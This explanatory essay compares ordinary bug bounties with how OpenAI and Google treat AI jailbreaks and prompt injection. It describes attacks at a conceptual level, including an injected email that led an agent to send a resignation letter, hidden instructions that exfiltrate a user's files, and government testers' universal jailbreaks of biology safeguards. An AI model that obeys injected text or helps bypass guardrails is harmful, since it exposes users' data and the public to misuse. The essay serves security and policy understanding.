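# Why bug bounty programmes rarely pay for AI jailbreaks that harm no one else

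## What bug bounties pay for and what a jailbreak is

A bug bounty, or vulnerability reward programme, is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in a company's products, if the flaws fall within its published rules. Google has run one for its websites since November 2010. Many other organisations, including the US Department of Defense, run theirs through HackerOne, a platform that hosts the rules, receives the reports and often does the initial checks.

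Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also run bug bounties. The large programmes mostly exclude jailbreaks, the best-known failure of these models, in which a user gets a model to produce something its makers trained it to refuse. Comparing a jailbreak with an ordinary software bug helps explain why.

### One report, from submission to payment

GitLab sells software that companies use to store and work on their source code. In December 2023 an outside researcher reported a flaw in its password-reset form that let anyone who knew a user's email address take over that user's account, without the victim clicking on anything. The report, *Account Takeover via Password Reset without user interactions* (asterion04, 2023), is short, with a summary, numbered steps and a few lines on impact.

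GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the handbook page that its security staff work from, describes what happens to a report like this. HackerOne's analysts triage it first, which means sorting incoming reports into valid, duplicate, out of scope and urgent. The scope is the written list of systems and kinds of flaw that a programme will pay for, and it clearly covers a password form on GitLab's own product. Many real flaws fall outside a programme's scope. Google, for instance, does not pay for flaws in Google-branded sites run by an outside vendor, and it normally does not pay for flaws in a company it bought less than six months ago.

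Then somebody follows the reporter's steps to see whether the same thing happens. GitLab usually trusts HackerOne's result and repeats the test only if the severity is unclear or there may be more to find. If a report relies on files the reporter hosts elsewhere, GitLab's staff build their own version, because the reporter's could be an attack.

Reviewers next search earlier reports and internal tickets for the same flaw. Programmes usually pay only the first person to find it, a rule Google sums up as "First in, best dressed". GitLab makes an exception when a later report shows that a known flaw does more damage than anyone had realised. It pays the later reporter the difference between the old award and the award for the new severity.

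For severity, GitLab uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that turns a handful of ratings into a number from 0 to 10. Some of the ratings describe the attack. Can someone do it over the internet? How hard is it? Does the attacker need an account first, and must the victim do anything? The others describe the damage, including whether it spreads past the faulty component. The password flaw had the worst possible value on every one of them, and GitLab (2024) published it as a 10.0. (If a report chains two new flaws together, GitLab scores each flaw and also the combination, and bases the bounty on the combination.)

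GitLab released the fix on 11 January 2024, twenty-two days after the report, in new versions of the software and in patches for several older ones. It traced the bug to a feature added in May 2023 that let users reset their passwords through a secondary email address. GitLab thanked asterion04 and said it had found no sign of abuse on the platforms it runs itself.

Nagaraj reports in a blog post about the case, *$35,000 Bounty*, that the reward was $35,000. Programmes can pay before the bug is fixed. GitLab pays part of the award at triage for bugs of medium severity or above. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* gives about two weeks from submission as the typical time to payment, but elsewhere puts payment after the fix, so practice presumably differs between programmes.

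Many reports are rejected, including some that are accurate. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, of which 1,400 had been rejected. That 14% is a poor guide to the true rate, because a report usually becomes public only with the programme's consent. For one common type of report, the reasons for rejection included that the company intended the behaviour and that the finding was valid but too minor to act on. They also compared near-identical reports with different outcomes and found that reporters with higher reputations tended to do better, so the decisions involve some human discretion.

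HackerOne uses the label "informative" for accurate reports that earn nothing. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a report closed this way contains valid information but requires no action. The reporter loses no reputation points, compared with five for a report closed as "not applicable".

### Whose data, and who got at it

Whether a bug earns a bounty depends largely on whether it could give someone power over something that isn't theirs. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, a guide to ordinary software, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that could let an attacker compromise a product's integrity, availability or confidentiality, which roughly means tampering with it, knocking it out, or reading what is in it without permission. In one of the guide's examples, a bug that lets an administrator change the permissions on any file on a machine is not a vulnerability,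 because administrators can do that anyway. The same bug would be a vulnerability if it let an ordinary user do so. In its list of severity classes, Microsoft says that administrator scenarios raise no security concerns "by definition", though they are still reliability issues.

The line between an ordinary user's powers and an administrator's is a security boundary, a limit that the system is meant to enforce between one party's data or powers and another's. Microsoft lists the boundaries it recognises in Windows. The simplest is the user boundary, which stops one user from reading or altering another's data without authorisation. Others lie between programs, between virtual machines, and between a website and the computer that displays it. When someone reports a flaw, Microsoft's staff check whether it defeats the purpose of a boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough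 for a security update. If it fails either test, by default they issue no update and consider fixing the flaw in a later version of Windows.

Windows also has protections that make an attack harder but that Microsoft does not promise will stop it. Microsoft calls these defence-in-depth features. One is User Account Control, the prompt that appears before a program makes system-wide changes. Microsoft does not by default issue a security update when someone bypasses such a feature, because the attacker would still need a flaw in a real security boundary, or a gullible user, to do any damage. Its bounties still cover many of these features, so a bounty programme can pay someone for defeating a safeguard that was never complete.

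Bug bounty programmes pay more for flaws that expose more. Under its rules as of February 2025, Google offered $13,337 for a flaw that let one person fetch another's saved home address. It offered $7,500 for a flaw of the same type that revealed only how many chat messages someone had sent in the past day, even though that flaw was on a more sensitive site. For a way to run one's own code on the server behind Google's login page, it offered $101,010, or 50% more if the report was outstanding. It offered nothing for running one's own code in one's own blog on Blogger, Google's blogging service. Google doesn't count that as a security bug, because authors control what goes on their blogs, as they would on any other website.

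The score also depends on how easy the attack is. On the day GitLab fixed the password flaw, it also fixed one that let a user run commands as another user. Though that sounds nearly as bad, it scored 7.3 because the attack was hard to carry out, required the attacker to already have high privileges and depended on some action by another user.

A researcher can prove such a flaw without hurting anybody. Google tells researchers to attack only their own accounts, so a typical proof uses two accounts owned by the researcher, one as the attacker and one as the victim. Google pays for the flaw because an attacker could use it against a stranger's account.

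### Guardrails, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Language models have a different sort of limit, called guardrails, which are measures meant to stop a model producing prohibited output. Companies train some guardrails into the model, so that it tends to refuse certain requests, and add others around it. For example, they may add a classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks any it classifies as prohibited.

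A jailbreak is a way for a user to make a model produce output that its guardrails are meant to prevent. A narrow jailbreak works only for particular requests, while a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of prohibited requests. The difference is one of degree, but it matters to anyone whose harmful project would need dozens of answers.

Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and people often confuse the two. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override the developer's. Suppose a shop sets up an assistant to discuss only orders, and a customer gets it to do his chemistry homework. He has overridden the shop's instructions without obtaining anything that safety rules prohibit. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well models resist jailbreaks, treats jailbreaking as the special case in which the user's input targets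 the safety rules. It also quotes a draft international standard, which states that jailbreaks "cannot be prevented entirely".

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on the user by someone else, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model acts on them against the user's interests. This works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's email all reach the model as text, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from material they should only read.

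### One assistant, four bypasses

An assistant might answer questions and be able to read its user's email and files. Its maker might have trained it to refuse requests for obscenity, lock-picking instructions and help with dangerous germs.

A user gets past the guardrails and obtains a filthy limerick about his boss. There is no obvious victim. He asked for the poem, which he could have written himself, and it appeared on his own screen. If he pins it up in the office, the boss has a complaint against him. A screenshot might embarrass the company, but the user crossed no security boundary, since he reached nobody else's data and gained no control over anybody else's account. Bounty programmes call a report a content-related issue when its only result is objectionable or prohibited output.

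Now he uses the same trick to learn how to open a common door lock without a key. This could conceivably harm someone else, because he could use the instructions to burgle a house. But hobbyists have explained lock-picking all over the web, and a search engine would have given him the same facts, probably in less time than the jailbreak took. Uplift is the usual word for the help a model gives a would-be wrongdoer beyond what other available sources already give. Here the uplift is about zero, and he has again crossed no boundary.

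Then he asks about growing a dangerous pathogen, and gets the kind of troubleshooting advice that otherwise comes from years in a specialist laboratory. The advice could make him much more capable of growing it. That puts members of the public at risk, possibly a great many of them, including people who may never have used the product. To harm them, he would still have to get the materials, do the work and release the result. But he has still crossed no security boundary in the sense that Microsoft uses for Windows, because the company's system sent text only to his own account and every other customer's chats and files are as private as before.

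One could dispute that last step, because Microsoft's guide explains confidentiality as limiting access to information to authorised people, and the company plainly did not authorise this user to have this information. On that reading, the guardrail is a boundary and he crossed it. But a boundary is a limit that the maker promises to enforce. If nobody can prevent jailbreaks entirely, a guardrail looks much more like User Account Control than like the separation between two users' files. This argument is about what a company can honestly promise, so a better guardrail would weaken it, and it does not show that the harm is small.

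In the last version, the user makes an ordinary request for her assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and sends her files to the attacker who wrote it. The victims are the user, her employer and anyone whose details were in the files. The harm reaches them through the product itself, and the attacker has crossed the clearest boundary on Microsoft's list, the one around a user's own data. This closely resembles the GitLab bug, and an analyst could check it in much the same way, with test accounts, even if the assistant wrote nothing offensive.

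### Two meanings of downstream impact

The boundary test puts the pathogen advice in the same category as the limerick, which will strike many readers as absurd. Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "downstream impact", which in this field means harm, shown or plausible, to someone other than the person who performed the bypass. Both the leaked files and an epidemic fit that definition, but the leak harms other users through the product, while an epidemic would harm the public through what the user did afterwards.

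Bug bounty rules developed around harm done through a product. Google's web rules, for example, work very well for a leaked file. They reward flaws that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data, and Google's panel judges a report by the impact it demonstrates, not by what might follow.

Much of the dispute over jailbreaks concerns harm to the public, where the only impact is what someone might later do with the answer. To assess the pathogen advice, someone must judge whether it is correct, whether the user could have found it elsewhere, and how many people have the skill and the wish to use it. Security engineers have no special expertise in these questions. A researcher also has no responsible way to demonstrate the harm, whereas an account takeover can be demonstrated on a spare account.

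The two differ more clearly in what has already happened when the bypass succeeds. Once an attacker has used the GitLab bug to reset the password and log in, the account's owner has lost control of it, whatever the attacker does next. But nobody has lost anything yet when the pathogen advice appears on the screen. The human decision that comes between a jailbreak and the harm doesn't fully explain the difference, because the GitLab bug would also have hurt no one until somebody decided to use it, and a thief who copies source code still has to do something with it.

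Security people do consider injuries outside the product. The newest version of CVSS has ratings for damage to a "subsequent system", meaning one beyond the system that contains the flaw. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, a technical listing of those ratings, includes a Safety value for a person who "can be predictably injured" when someone exploits a vulnerability. A hospital pump that stops because an attacker broke into the network would be an obvious candidate. The value could perhaps also cover the victims of a pathogen that somebody grew with a chatbot's help, if an injury still counts as predictable when it depends on months of another person's laboratory work. But that question arises only when an analyst has a vulnerability to score, and under the ordinary definitions the jailbreak does not involve one.

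## OpenAI: jailbreaks are not discrete bugs that can be fixed

OpenAI opened its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, less than five months after it released ChatGPT. It runs the programme on Bugcrowd, a platform similar to HackerOne. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2023) offered $200 for minor findings and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones. More than 500 people had signed up by the next day, when Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, counted 14 flaws. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, though one researcher had earned $6,500.

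OpenAI wanted reports about logins and permissions, payments, and the interfaces that connect its models to other software, not about what ChatGPT wrote. Its rules had a warning in capitals, "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT.", above a list of things that OpenAI would not pay for. The list included jailbreaks and getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things or write malicious code. OpenAI also ruled out hallucinations, which are things the model makes up. If a user asks a chatbot for secret passwords, it may well invent some, and a chatbot pretending to be a computer can print convincing results for commands that no computer ran.

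OpenAI made one exception, rewarding reports about prompts and responses if these had an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service within scope. Its rule on running code suggests what it meant by verifiable. ChatGPT can run Python programs inside a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI treats this as a feature. Researchers who believe they have run code outside the sandbox must send the output of a standard command that identifies the machine, and OpenAI published the output they would see if they were still inside. A researcher who used a jailbreak to get out of the sandbox could therefore earn a bounty for the escape, but not for the jailbreak alone.

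OpenAI allowed people to look for jailbreaks and gave them a separate feedback form. Its safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules, also covered research on model behaviour. OpenAI said it might reward academic research on model safety "in some very limited cases".

### The reason, in steps

In its rules from before March 2025, OpenAI wrote that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Dealing with them often takes substantial research and a broader approach, so reports about them should go to the researchers who can use them to improve the model, rather than to the bounty queue. The argument dates from the programme's launch, when TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted the sentence about discrete bugs.

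That sentence contains two claims, that jailbreaks are not discrete bugs and that they cannot be fixed. The first matters because programmes normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, so their staff must be able to tell whether two reports describe the same one. This was easy with the GitLab password bug, because anyone who reported it later was reporting the same mistake in the same code.

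A language model's refusals come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers at once, so no line of code contains the mistake. This makes it hard to count jailbreaks as separate bugs. Suppose one researcher reports a prompt that gets past the guardrails, a second reports a reworded version the next day, and a third gets the same prohibited answer with an entirely different prompt. One could say that they found the same bug if a single repair stops all three prompts, but nobody would know until OpenAI had made the repair and tested it. The same difficulty affects OpenAI's promise of public credit to the first person who reports a unique vulnerability that leads to a change in code or configuration. It is also not obvious that retraining a model counts as either kind of change.

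This is a real difficulty, though ordinary programmes cope with a milder form of it whenever they check for duplicate reports. The claim that jailbreaks can't be fixed matters more, because OpenAI would have little reason to pay for a report it couldn't use.

### What a repair fixes

OpenAI has two main ways to respond to a jailbreak. It can retrain the model or change the systems around it, for instance by training a new classifier.

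In this kind of retraining, engineers collect attacks that work and train the model on them until they work less often. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process for indirect prompt injection. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent, a model that can click, type and send messages for the user. OpenAI trained a second model to attack the agent. The attacking model writes a malicious email or web page, a simulator returns a record of how the agent would respond, and the attacking model revises its text and tries again. In one case, it planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter.

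OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released it to all Atlas users. That should stop many of those attacks and similar ones, although OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the training. It doesn't stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and OpenAI conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Retraining against jailbreaks has the same limits, and a model that refuses more attackers may also refuse more of the nurses and biology students who ask about pathogens.

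A classifier is separate from the model, so a company can replace it without retraining the model. One that screens outputs may catch a prohibited answer regardless of the prompt. Anthropic trained a classifier after a jailbreak report about its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026. But the model still produces the answer, and the user gets it whenever the classifier misses it. A classifier for biology also doesn't cover other subjects.

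The best evidence on how much these repairs achieve comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the institute's staff spent several months, from May 2025, looking for universal jailbreaks in the biology safeguards of two products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They attacked prototypes, then attacked again after OpenAI had strengthened them. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further.

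Some of the problems the institute found were configuration errors that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI corrected them. Such an error is a discrete bug, even though its only effect is to let a user obtain prohibited text. The term "jailbreak" describes the result, which may be caused by the model's training or by an incorrect setting.

The other results were more mixed. By the end of the work, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks against the full system, but only with sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably detect a real attacker doing the same and that it would ban the account. So the repairs made a successful attack slower and riskier, but still possible.

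The institute's work was also very different from a bounty programme. Its staff had versions of the models with some guardrails removed, could read the internal reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and met OpenAI's engineers about once a week. OpenAI had switched off account bans for them. It is unclear how much an anonymous report containing one prompt would have contributed. OpenAI's claim that these issues need "substantial research" looks right for most of what the institute found, but its claim that they cannot be directly fixed is too strong, because OpenAI did fix some of them that way.

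### Paying for flaws that have no complete fix

Bounty programmes sometimes pay for flaws that have no complete fix. Microsoft does so for many defence-in-depth features in Windows. OpenAI now pays for some prompt injection attacks, a problem it has said is unlikely ever to be solved. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports that OpenAI will also pay up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, through a separate programme with restricted entry.

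A single prompt injection attack may be fixable even if the whole class is not. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another government testing body, found two conventional software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Neither seemed useful to an attacker until CAISI's staff combined them with a hijack of the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed it within one business day. The attack needed every part to work, so OpenAI could stop it without solving prompt injection. Some jailbreaks can also be fixed individually, as the configuration errors show.

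OpenAI's better argument is about cost. A bounty promises payment to anyone who meets its terms. If OpenAI paid for every jailbreak, and each repair left others to find, researchers could collect money for variants indefinitely while the model became only slightly safer. Anyone with an account can try to write a jailbreak, so OpenAI would receive many reports, most of them trivial. Too many such reports can force a programme to close. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of unreliable reports, many written with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

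A report can be worth paying for, however, even if it doesn't lead to a complete fix. The company can learn from it how much effort it takes to defeat its guardrails, and can use it in the next round of training. OpenAI asks for jailbreak reports through its feedback form and says its researchers can use them to improve the model, but it doesn't pay for them. A researcher who has spent weeks on a serious jailbreak therefore has little to gain from telling OpenAI privately, and could get more attention by posting it online.

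Both arguments seem right, but about different jailbreaks. The cost argument is convincing for the filthy limerick, because OpenAI could receive thousands like it. It is much weaker for a jailbreak that yields expert help with a pathogen, because a company could limit the bill by paying only for specified kinds of dangerous answer, or only up to a fixed budget. The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks is a good reason not to pay for every one, but it doesn't justify refusing to pay for any.

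### The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a second public programme on Bugcrowd, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that pose a real risk of abuse but do not count as security vulnerabilities. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) again excluded jailbreaks and listed three categories that it would pay for.

The largest category is agentic risks, meaning harm done by models that can act. It includes attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks somebody else's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's private information. The hijack must work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI will also pay if one of its agents does something prohibited on OpenAI's own website at scale, or takes another harmful action not on the list, provided the researcher can point to "plausible and material harm". The category extends to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard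 for connecting models to outside services such as email and databases, but researchers must follow each service's terms.

The 50% rule presumably exists because models are partly random, so the same email may hijack an agent once and fail the next time. If an attack works half the time, an analyst who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. But the rule is a poor measure of danger. An attack that worked 2% of the time would fall far short of the threshold, yet someone who sent it to 100,000 people with vulnerable agents could expect about 2,000 victims.

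OpenAI's proprietary information forms a second category. Before answering, some models work through a problem in text that OpenAI hides from the user. OpenAI will pay for model outputs that reveal proprietary information about this reasoning. This is as close as the public programme comes to paying for a jailbreak, because the researcher types a prompt and text that OpenAI wanted to withhold appears on the researcher's own screen. It isn't obvious why this should be a more discrete bug than a leak of pathogen advice, or an easier one to fix, and the clearest difference is that it harms OpenAI itself.

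The remaining category is account and platform integrity. It covers ways to bypass controls on automated use, make an account look more trustworthy than it is, or evade a suspension or ban. (Flaws that give someone data or features beyond their permissions belong in the older security programme.) Evading bans would give someone much more time to practise jailbreaking, and OpenAI was relying on bans when it argued that a real attacker would struggle to repeat the UK institute's work. OpenAI will therefore pay for a flaw that helps someone develop a jailbreak, but not for the jailbreak itself.

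ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that every finding must also be a consistently reproducible design or implementation issue in a current product, and that researchers may use only their own test accounts as victims. There must also be clear steps that would address the problem. OpenAI says it aims to reward "bug fixes" and cannot reward requests for "general product improvements". It made the same argument in 2023, but now applies it to every report in the programme. A researcher who finds a jailbreak can usually recommend only that OpenAI train the model better, which closely resembles a general product improvement.

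The safety programme's top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, while the security programme offered up to $100,000 at the time. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found that OpenAI had rewarded two safety reports in the first few days, for an average of $500. The security programme had by then rewarded 417 reports, with a recent average of about $591. A few days of results are weak evidence of how strictly OpenAI applies the new rules.

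### What the safety programme leaves open

OpenAI did not explain in the announcement why a programme about safety should leave out jailbreaks, but its two examples of excluded jailbreaks suggest a reason. In one, the model uses rude language, and in the other it gives information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. They closely resemble the limerick and the lock-picking instructions, which are the easy cases. Hardly anyone thinks OpenAI should pay for rude words, and the examples don't show how it would treat the pathogen advice.

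For that, OpenAI pointed to the private campaigns it runs from time to time on particular kinds of harm, including biology. In a private campaign, it can choose who takes part and which questions they try to get answered. A public bounty on dangerous biology would invite everyone with a Bugcrowd account to extract the information that the guardrails protect, and OpenAI would need analysts who could tell whether the answers were right. These problems seem a stronger reason for the exclusion than the argument that jailbreaks are not discrete bugs, though OpenAI does not cite them. However, a researcher who finds a serious jailbreak outside a campaign, or on a subject that no campaign covers, still has no way to be paid for it.

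According to the announcement, OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside the three categories "on a case-by-case basis" if there is a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It is unclear whether a jailbreak could qualify. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks outright, but three sentences later it excludes general bypasses of its content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", which seems to leave room for bypasses that have such an impact.

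It is also unclear whether "user harm" includes harm to people who have never used the product. If it doesn't, the clause would cover another customer exposed to a scam by a flaw, but not the victims of an epidemic. A configuration error like the one the UK institute found would have an obvious, discrete remedy, whereas a weakness in the model's training would not, even if both produced the same dangerous answer. The researcher usually can't tell which of them caused the result. OpenAI decides rewards at its discretion, so nobody can know in advance how it will resolve these questions.

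### Higher rewards for security flaws

Meanwhile, OpenAI has begun paying much more for ordinary security flaws. In March 2025 it raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. On 2 November 2026 it announced another increase. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now has a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional ones still have a base reward of up to $100,000, which bonuses can raise to $172,000.

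Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker read other users' messages. OpenAI multiplies the $100,000 base by 1.30 if the feature is new and by 1.15 if the report is of high quality, then applies a loyalty bonus for researchers with a long record in the programme. The result is $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15. Multiplying the $30,000 base by the same three figures gives about $51,577, the amount Clubic quotes from OpenAI for a flaw that takes over someone's ChatGPT account with one click. That flaw would previously have earned $6,500. These are illustrations, and OpenAI has not said that it has paid anyone such a sum. The firm Parameter Labs had earlier received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

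OpenAI will apply the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for, and will top up rewards from the 30 days before the announcement. None of the three outlets mentions a change to the exclusion of jailbreaks, which very probably still stands. OpenAI restated it for the safety programme in March 2026, and it would be odd for OpenAI to accept jailbreaks in the security programme, which has a narrower purpose, while rejecting them in the safety programme. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue in which companies number known software flaws. Its CVE policy does call them "vulnerabilities" of "AI model safety", but asks people to report them elsewhere (OpenAI, 2025).

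## Google: a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems

Google has refused to pay for jailbreaks since October 2023, when it first offered bounties for flaws in generative AI. Some of its reasons match OpenAI's, but its rules depend more on who is harmed, and it pays nothing for a prohibited answer that appears only in the reporter's own session. Two years later, Google also argued that bounties are the wrong format for content problems.

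### The criteria of October 2023

Google (2023) published its criteria as a table of attack scenarios, each marked in or out of scope. The first category, prompt attacks, covered prompts written to make a model behave in ways that the application's makers did not intend. Google would pay for a prompt injection that is invisible to the victim and changes the victim's account or assets. It would also pay for an injection into a tool if the tool's response is used to make decisions that directly affect other users. It would not pay for "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session", and gave jailbreaks as the example. Google's AI products already had a separate channel for reporting such content.

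The other categories followed much the same pattern. Google would pay researchers for extracting sensitive, non-public items from a model's training data, but not for extracting public ones. It would pay for tampering with a model, for instance by planting material in its training data, only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. Inputs that reliably fooled a security control were in scope if an attacker could profit from the mistake. Stealing the exact design or weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of a confidential model was also in scope. Almost every attack that Google would pay for had a victim, either another user or Google itself.

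### Harm that is already possible with other tools

Google's table also ruled out reports of harmful uses that were "already possible with other tools". Its two examples were finding a vulnerability in open-source software, which publicly available analysis tools can do, and answering a harmful question whose answer is already online. This rule compares the model with the alternatives, as did the 2026 severity scale that followed the Claude Fable 5 suspension.

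Suppose a researcher jailbreaks Gemini, Google's chatbot, and gets lock-picking instructions. The report does not qualify under this rule, both because the instructions are widely available online and because the researcher got them in his own session.

A second researcher reports a jailbreak that yields expert advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. If nobody could find that advice online, the rule about other tools does not exclude the report. Google would still refuse to pay, because this researcher also got the answer in his own session. When a report's only result is prohibited text, the rule can therefore only add a second reason to reject it.

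If Google ever dropped its exclusion for problems confined to the user's own session, a test of whether something is possible without the model would matter, because it would separate advice about locks from advice about pathogens. The test would need some work first, because its answer is yes or no, whereas uplift, the amount of help the model adds, is a matter of degree. For example, the pathogen advice might exist in fragments across forty papers, and somebody would have to decide whether that counts as available.

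Google's example of open-source software has the same problem. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) reported that Google's AI-based tools had found previously unknown flaws in widely used, well-tested software, which earlier tools had presumably missed. A model that let an amateur find such flaws would help him a great deal, even though people could find vulnerabilities in open-source software long before such models existed.

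### Lessons from the first year

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of the scheme. Two closely resemble OpenAI's: duplicates are hard to recognise, and preventing every jailbreak may be infeasible. The third is that jailbreaks typically affect the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. This doesn't imply that the harm is small, and Google accepted that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". It also acknowledged that researchers kept asking it to include them.

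Google also had trouble reproducing AI reports, even well-written ones with a clear video. Closely related models can respond differently to the same prompt, and further training can make a problem disappear and come back. Sometimes the staff couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the result appeared only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, they would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This is a serious problem for any bounty programme, but it affects the prompt injections Google pays for as well as the jailbreaks it doesn't.

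By then Google had received more than 140 AI reports and paid more than $50,000. About one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across all Google's bounties. So AI reports were not unusually wasteful, at least under rules that excluded jailbreaks.

Google planned to give grants to particular researchers to study jailbreaks and other problems its reward programme excluded. It hoped to learn how to classify these problems' impact and recognise duplicates. It was therefore willing to pay for work on jailbreaks if it could choose the researchers.

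### The AI programme of October 2025

Until October 2025 Google handled many AI reports through its Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays for ways to misuse its products. It then moved them into a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program with its own rules and reward tables. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two of Google's security managers admitting that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear".

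Kotsovinos and Flynn put Google's earlier payments for AI flaws at more than $430,000. Invited researchers probably earned much of that. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 that produced more than 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards, or roughly $5,700 per report. For the first year of AI bounties, Google (2025) counted over 150 reports and over $55,000, or roughly $370 per report. Google selects the people at its events, which may explain most of the difference in reward per report. The two sums together exceed $430,000, so the published total presumably leaves out some event money.

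The new programme has eight categories of attack. The highest rewards are for rogue actions, in which an attacker changes a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives a maximum of $20,000 for these in flagship products, including Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail. The maximum is $15,000 in a second tier that includes AI Studio and Jules. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier.

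The remaining categories pay much less. Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* lists a cap of $5,000 each for phishing enablement, model theft and context manipulation, which means making a lasting change to a victim's AI environment. Google pays even less for getting around access controls, using features without authorisation and blocking other users' access to a product. Google can increase all these base rewards for a report's quality and novelty, bringing the most that any one report can earn to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

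Google's reward programme excludes direct prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment issues, meaning cases in which a model's behaviour departs from what its makers intended. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both list the first exclusion as "prompt injections", without "direct". Taken literally, that would exclude some of the attacks for which Google pays most. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* reports that one of Google's examples of a rogue action is an indirect prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door. Particle News adds an example of data theft, in which an indirect injection summarises a victim's emails and sends the summary to the attacker. So the exclusion can only cover direct injection. A researcher could earn the top reward for showing how to hijack somebody else's assistant, but would earn nothing for overriding a developer's instructions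 in his own chat.

### The argument about format

In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Google said it does not believe a reward programme is "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It said its programme exists to encourage reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse, with timely and valuable rewards for researchers. Google wants people to report content problems through the feedback tools inside each product.

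According to Kotsovinos and Flynn, the feedback tools record details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose what the model did. The teams then respond with long-term safety training across the whole model. On this account, a bounty report contains too little information, and bounties, which pay quickly, are better suited to problems that can be fixed quickly than to ones that take months of training.

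The point about information fits Google's trouble with reproducing reports, because a researcher who pastes an answer into a form may not know which version of Gemini produced it or what else the product had given the model. But Google could let researchers file the report inside the product and then claim a reward. In its review of the first year, Google wrote that it would look for ways to collect this information safely. Reports of indirect prompt injection need much of the same information, and Google accepts those through the bounty.

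Slow training does not prevent a quick reward either. GitLab makes part-payments at triage, and Google could similarly pay for a jailbreak once its staff had confirmed that it worked and decided how much it mattered, then do the training later.

Google's abuse programme is a better test of the argument. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. Google distinguishes this from a security vulnerability, which has a loophole to fix. An abuse risk is often inherent in the feature, so Google usually wants to keep the feature and add protections that limit its misuse.

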